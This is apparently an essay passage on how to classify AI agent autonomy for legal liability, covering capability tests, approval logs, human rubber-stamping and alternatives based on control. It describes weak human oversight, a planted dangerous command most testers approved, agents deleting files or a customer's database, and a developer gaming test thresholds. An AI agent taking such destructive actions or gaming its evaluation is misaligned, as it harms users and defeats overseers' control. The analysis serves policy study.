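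Each of these scales needs a way to determine an agent's level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, in which researchers set tasks and count how many the agent completes. These tests show how much an agent can do alone, but not whether anyone lets it act alone.

Feng and colleagues propose adding a standby user to the test. The agent first works without help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, the user may give approvals in the next round, then advice, then more help, until the agent passes. If the pass mark is 80%, for example, an agent that completes 62% of the tasks alone and 84% when someone answers its requests for approval would be level 4.

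This procedure measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, although the proposal defines autonomy as how far an agent is *designed* to act without its user. An error-prone agent that never asks before acting might pass only with a great deal of help, and so receive a low autonomy level. That level would suggest close supervision, even though this kind of agent is the most likely to delete something by mistake.

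A second method is to read the code that connects the model to its tools. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring AI agent autonomy*, 2025) examined ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. One line of AutoGen code can set whether an agent consults a person always, only before finishing, or never. The researchers concluded that eight of the applications could run arbitrary code and that seven never consulted the user.

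Reading code is inexpensive, and nobody has to run a possibly dangerous agent. But the three raters agreed only moderately about what actions each application could take, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 overall. This is partly because developers add their own tools, which makes the limits hard to find. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every click is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it only after several failed attempts, which can't be settled from the code alone. Outsiders usually can't read the code of commercial products.

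Usage logs record how much people supervise AI agents. The developer normally holds these logs, so the most detailed figures come from a company with an interest in how readers interpret them.

### How often users let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, against 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the logs whether experienced users were watching during the stretches they didn't interrupt.

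Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures elapsed time and the second measures task difficulty, but Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

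Even a user who approves every action by hand may not be supervising much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

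Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that the check missed 11% of the commands. He wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hidden instructions.

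Wu and colleagues found similar problems with approvals. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and grow more relaxed, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People working on systems that could injure someone also reported approving without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action.

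Sometimes an agent's request for approval is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

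Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules that some participants wrote in advance about what the agent could do blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approving actions one at a time or having another model review them. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

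### One session classified four ways

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent as a "copilot" and says that the programmer stays in charge of every step. By default, the agent proposes a plan, invites changes to it and asks before each action. A programmer accepts the plan without reading it, and the agent takes 200 actions. She reads 12 of its requests and approves the other 188 unread. In tests with nobody present, the same agent completes 85% of similar tasks, above the 80% pass mark.

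| Basis for classifying | Evidence | Closest level on the scale by Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A "copilot", with the programmer in charge of every step | 1, operator |
| Capability | Passes the test without help | 5, observer |
| Setting | Proposes a plan, invites changes and asks before each action | 3, consultant |
| Actual use | The programmer reads 12 of 200 requests and changes nothing | 4, approver |

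Some of these choices are debatable. Actual use could count as level 5, because she acted only as an observer for 188 of the actions. But no single level fits all four rows.

Suppose that one of the 200 actions wipes a customer's database. If she chose the 12 requests at random and would have stopped any dangerous one she read, her chance of preventing the loss was 12 in 200, or 6%. Anthropic's testers did about as well late in long sessions. She would have done better by choosing requests that looked risky, unless the dangerous one was a harmless-looking script.

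Interface's scale isn't identical to the one in the table, but the rule in its main text gives a rough idea of who would pay. Users are in charge up to level 3, so the programmer would pay if the agent were classified by its label or setting, and the developer would pay if it were classified by its capability or actual use.

The log could support either side. It would show that she approved all 200 actions but, if it also records times, that 188 of those approvals took about a second each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting evidence such as how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them, because an agent whose approvals are a formality is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It also suggests planting faulty proposals, blocked before they can do damage, to see whether reviewers notice them.

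Classifying an agent by how each person uses it rewards carelessness. The less a programmer reads the agent's approval requests, the higher the agent's level and the smaller her share of the blame. The SAE scale avoids this by ignoring how drivers behave. It would be fairer to classify an agent by what most of its users do. If nearly all of them approve requests without reading them, and the developer can see this in its own logs, the developer can foresee that its approval step will fail, and a court could hold it responsible for relying on that step. The programmer's own neglect could still count against her.

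### The argument for classifying by capability

The strongest reason to classify AI agents by capability is that a developer can't change what an agent can do by describing it differently. Developers choose the labels for their agents and benefit from them. An agent's settings are better evidence than its label, but users can change them, and so can developers after the sale.

Claude Code shows how quickly a classification can go out of date. In February 2026 its default was to ask the user to approve each action. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, where an automated check decides which actions go ahead. In October Anthropic announced that it was extending the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic was open about the change, and by its own figures the product became safer. But a regulator who had classified Claude Code by its February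 default would have been wrong by the end of August. The change also moved much of the checking from the user to Anthropic's software, although Anthropic's consumer terms from October 2025 had made users responsible for all of Claude's actions.

Autonomy settings also vary between users. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents for 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. A regulator cannot record a single autonomy level for a product when that level depends so heavily on the user.

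Feng and colleagues favour ranking agents by autonomy, but they supply another argument for classifying them by capability. An agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so once the user clicks "approve" sit at different levels of autonomy, but they pose much the same risk because approving is so easy. AI companies already use capability thresholds in the safety frameworks that set their precautions for dangerous models, and Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Those thresholds don't determine who is liable for harm.

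Capability is a reasonable basis for duties that make sense however people use a product, such as testing it, keeping logs and reporting failures. In California, a reporting duty based on capability could have produced the figures on driver takeovers that nobody outside Tesla has. Capability is a weaker basis for deciding who pays after an accident, because what the person could have done also matters.

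### The argument against

Making an agent ask before important steps changes how the product works, but it doesn't reduce the developer's obligations under a rule based only on capability. Suppose compliance with the rules for autonomous agents costs $30 per user each year, and a genuine approval step costs $10 in lost sales because customers find it annoying. If the rules depend on autonomy, the developer keeps the approval step and saves a net $20. If they depend on capability, it pays the $30 either way and can save $10 by removing the step. Interface makes the same argument about liability: developers would have little reason to build controls for users if the law ignored how autonomous an agent is.

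Capability is also a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is in a particular place. The same agent might draft menus for one hotel and control the boiler at another. Interface treats capability as only one part of the risk, along with where someone deploys the agent and how much control the user keeps.

Developers could game the thresholds. A developer that wanted to avoid level 5 could make its agent ask one unnecessary question in every task. Nobody would be there to answer, so the agent would stall, fail the first round and receive a lower level. The developer could then remove the question in an update. Private tests and renewals would catch some of this if the outside body noticed the update.

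Tests also go out of date quickly. METR's five-hour estimate, which Anthropic quoted in February 2026, was for Claude Opus 4.5. By August Anthropic was recommending Claude Opus 5 for work lasting hours. Legislators might choose a pass mark that separates strong agents from weak ones, but nearly every agent on sale could soon meet it, and the category would no longer help regulators decide which agents to examine. Raising the pass mark regularly would solve that, but developers couldn't plan around a requirement that kept changing.

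Anthropic objects more narrowly to rules that require people to approve every action. It argues that regulators should ask whether a person can monitor an agent and intervene. This position suits Anthropic's business, since it sells agents that act without approval, but its experiment with the planted command supports the objection. Its proposed standard would be demanding if regulators applied it seriously. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, users of five of the 30 agents could not easily steer or stop a task between sending the request and receiving the result. A contract that requires those users to supervise the agent understates the agent's autonomy.

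### Alternatives to a scale

Courts could examine what the agent did and ignore labels and levels. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the goals an agent pursued as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. A court would then use this evidence to trace the fault back to the developers, deployers and users whose choices produced the behaviour. The agent itself would have no legal status and, as under California's AB 316, its independence would not excuse anyone.

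In the PocketOS case, the missing safety feature would be the clearest evidence of the three, since the agent's later explanation is unreliable evidence of what it had predicted. Like the tests for a defective design in Benavides, this approach gives a developer little to gain from understating the agent's autonomy in its label. However, it applies only after the harm and requires expert witnesses in each case, which a subscriber who lost $2,000 is unlikely to pay for.

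A cheaper alternative would be for courts to presume against a company whose marketing contradicts its legal documents. If a company advertises an agent that works while you sleep but its terms require you to review the agent's actions, a court would presume that nobody could have supervised the agent unless the developer proved otherwise. This would extend the EU's AI Act, which counts sales statements as evidence of a system's intended purpose, and Yao's proposal to let courts presume against a party that withholds its logs. The marketing and terms would be public, so even a claimant with little money could use them as evidence.

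But a contradiction does not show which statement is wrong. The California DMV found that Tesla's advertising was false, so presuming it was true would have treated cars that needed a driver as if they did not. The developer should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with usage data. The presumption also would not apply to a company that used modest language everywhere.

The third alternative is to base liability on control, which is the principle behind Interface's scale and doesn't strictly need levels. Kolt approaches the same problem through the law on people who act for others, and asks what authority an agent has, what its user can find out about its work and whether it is loyal to her. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and penalties, will work on software that makes, at great speed and scale, decisions nobody can interpret. He wants new technical and legal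 infrastructure to make agents more visible and liability clearer.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to AI agents, because agents are software and don't respond to incentives as people do. They would use the law as a list of harms to prevent, many of them through the programming interfaces that determine what an agent can do on other companies' systems. For example, a hosting company could refuse to delete a live database without a second confirmation. This is a good way to avoid losses, but when a safeguard fails or nobody builds one, a court still has to decide who pays.

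Control is a better guide than capability for that decision, because a developer gets credit for giving its users a real chance to intervene. But control is harder to prove. Interface leaves open when a user counts as being in charge of an agent. The programmer with 200 requests could have stopped any one of them, but reading them all carefully could have taken more than an hour. A court would have to decide how much of that time the developer could reasonably expect her to spend, and it would need logs to do so. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they log or audit what their agents do.
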